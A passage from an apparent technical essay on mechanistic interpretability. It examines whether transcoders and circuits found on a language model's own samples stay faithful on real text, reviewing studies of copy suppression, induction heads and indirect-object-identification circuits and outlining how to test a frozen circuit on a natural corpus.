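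As with reconstruction error, low scores on real prompts point to failed transfer only if a transcoder fitted on real text scores higher on the same prompts.

Another useful test is to run the model with the transcoder in place and no error correction. On passages from public pretraining data, Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token 50% of the time. They used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder than it would be on average text.

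### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder with small errors may still compute its output differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that outputs the absolute value of each input. A transcoder fitted on varied data learned the correct solution, with one latent for positive values and one for negative values of each input.

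Olah then made 5% of the data identical copies of one example, in which the first three inputs were 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned a new latent that detected this example and produced its whole output, and the ordinary latents for those three inputs stopped firing on it. The transcoder therefore needed one active latent instead of three, but the model itself processes that example like any other. Whether such latents formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

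Olah calls the note very preliminary, and it does not discuss sampled text. But the repetitive loops and stock phrases in sampled text are also repeated data, so they could plausibly cause the same problem. The resulting circuit would reconstruct the loops well and have small error nodes, yet describe a mechanism the model doesn't have. Web text contains duplicates too, so near-duplicates are worth removing from both kinds of text before fitting. In the toy model, Olah also removed the false latent by training the transcoder to match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

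Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how a model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same result. Changing the fitting text probably wouldn't prevent this, because the shortcut is possible whenever latents can write directly to later layers.

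Interventions can detect some of these failures. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on other latents with the influence the graphs implied, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the model and to the version built from the transcoder. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. Repeating both tests on sampled and real prompts would show whether the graphs' predictions get worse on real text even where the error nodes are small.

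### Mechanisms checked on natural text

The most thorough check of this kind concerns one attention head in GPT-2 small. Studies of narrow tasks had found heads that consistently made the correct answer less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of these heads on OpenWebText and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head makes that word less likely. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely.

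To measure how much this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with removing the head's whole direct effect on the output. If $D_{kept}$ and $D_{removed}$ are the average KL divergences from the model's normal predictions in those two cases, the share explained is

$$1-\frac{D_{kept}}{D_{removed}}$$

Over OpenWebText, it was 76.9%. For the 1% of tokens where removing the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%.

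McDougall and colleagues also tested a prediction from the weights alone. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the weights imply that when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. On real text where the head attended strongly to a token, this was true 78.2% of the time. So a claim based on weights can hold up well on natural text. But this test used the model's own weights, while a virtual weight between transcoder latents also depends on the text used to fit the transcoders, which could distort it.

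The evidence on induction heads gives less support to simplified descriptions. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, so if "Aunt Sally" has already appeared, a second "Aunt" leads to "Sally". Researchers often study them on artificial repeated sequences, but Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small models on real Java functions and found a head that seemed to follow the induction pattern.

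They then simplified the heads one at a time, keeping only the 16 most important directions of the vectors that determine where each head attends. Among characters in repeated words that the original model predicted correctly, simplifying the induction-like head left the prediction unchanged 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on programming languages the model had not been trained on. The model's copying mechanism therefore worked in the new languages, but the simplified version captured less of it.

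Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification on more varied data might reduce the gap. They also warn that features can be important on new text even if they account for little of the variance. The experiment simplified attention rather than MLP blocks, but a transcoder fitted on samples has a similar risk.

Attribution graphs treat the attention pattern as given, whatever the text, so they show that a predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the induction head attended there. Testing an induction circuit on real text requires a method that also explains the attention pattern.

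### Circuits that fail on other prompts

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is one of the best studied in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The proposed circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. Researchers have tested it on new templates, but no one seems to have published a test of the whole circuit on naturally occurring sentences.

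In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences such as "Mary was happy" so that both names appeared more than once, which should make the proposed method fail. They measured the logit difference, or how strongly the model or circuit favours the right name over the wrong one. They then divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's to get the circuit's faithfulness.

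| Mentions of the right name | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model on the new prompts, so it no longer described the model. This happened because researchers test a circuit by replacing activations outside it with averages. The averages hid the extra mentions of "Mary" from the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit always discarded "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% overlap in connections. The original circuit lacked connections that became important when the wording changed.

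Circuits can vary with a prompt's wording even within the standard task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. The circuits clustered by prompt format, although many of the signals between components recurred across templates.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this more broadly. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and looked for a separate circuit for each. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on the tasks it could do reasonably well. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested whether each variant's circuit was still faithful on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs,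 only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Circuits were most robust on completing repeated sequences, the standard task for studying induction, where all nine pairs transferred both ways.

In one task, the prompt listed objects and their boxes, then asked what a particular box contained. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A model's own samples could hide a difference like this by containing mostly the easy case. If 90% of the cases in the samples are like the first kind and 10% like the second, the circuit's average faithfulness would be about 0.86. With equal numbers of each in the real corpus, it would be 0.60. (This assumes that the model performs the task equally strongly in both cases.)

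Finding a circuit on a broader mixture of prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic prompts with prompts about objects and boxes, and found one circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.92 on the first task and 0.70 on the second. Circuits found separately for each task scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, and the combined circuit had mostly merged the connections of the two separate circuits. So high faithfulness on a varied real corpus doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism.

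### The nearest evidence on sampled text

No study seems to have fitted transcoders or found circuits on a model's own samples and then tested them on a real corpus. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders tuned partly on rollouts, but Google has not published a test of this kind for them. Researchers usually fit transcoders on real text and then apply them to the model's own output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) fitted transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10 billion tokens of web text to study the model's reasoning.

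Copy suppression works in much the same way across a whole web corpus, but a circuit can also fail after a small change in the prompt. The results above don't show how often a circuit found on sampled text would fail on real text, so each circuit needs its own test.

### Testing a circuit on a real corpus

The first step is to freeze the circuit, including its latents, connections and transcoder, because adjusting any of them on the test text would amount to searching for a new circuit. Circuits found on templates are often defined by fixed token positions. To apply them to ordinary sentences, those positions have to be replaced with roles, such as "the second mention of the subject".

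The next step is to find natural cases of the behaviour. For IOI, these would be passages in which two names appear, one is repeated, and the next token is the other name. The search should use the text rather than the circuit's latents, because selecting passages where the latents fire would exclude the cases the circuit misses. Reporting how often the model itself fails also helps, since a circuit can only explain behaviour the model shows.

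Rai and colleagues' measure of faithfulness then gives the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the average logit difference, *G* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the model with the circuit replaced as well. Averages used as replacement values should come from the real corpus. Looking at individual cases also helps, because a circuit that overshoots on half of them and undershoots on the other half can still average close to 1.

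A high score on matching passages does not measure how much the circuit matters elsewhere. Researchers can test this by removing the circuit while the model reads a random stretch of the corpus and counting the tokens on which the model's predictions change by more than a chosen amount. Reading a sample of those tokens may reveal other roles for the circuit. For the copy-suppression head, the 5% of tokens where it had the largest effects accounted for half of its reduction in loss, and 80% of the cases sampled from them were copy suppression.

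In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compare a proposed circuit with random ones. They build each random circuit by adding random paths between the model's input and output until it is as large as the proposed circuit. They then test whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of the random ones. With 100 random circuits, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the usual 5% significance level.

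A well-chosen circuit can easily be more faithful than random circuits. The IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections. Yet Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and half of the year-comparison circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. Gradually increasing the size of the random circuits makes the comparison more informative. Shi and colleagues also test whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. They warn that this result depends on the values substituted for the removed parts, so it should not be the only test. They tested both circuits on artificial prompts, and passing on those does not guarantee passing on natural text.

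If a circuit does badly on real text, two more runs can help locate the cause. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness is 0.90 on sampled prompts and 0.55 on real ones. A new circuit found on separate real prompts with the same transcoder reaches 0.80, and one found with a transcoder fitted on real text reaches 0.88. Most of the loss then came from using sampled prompts to find the original circuit, and fixing that takes much less compute than refitting the transcoder.
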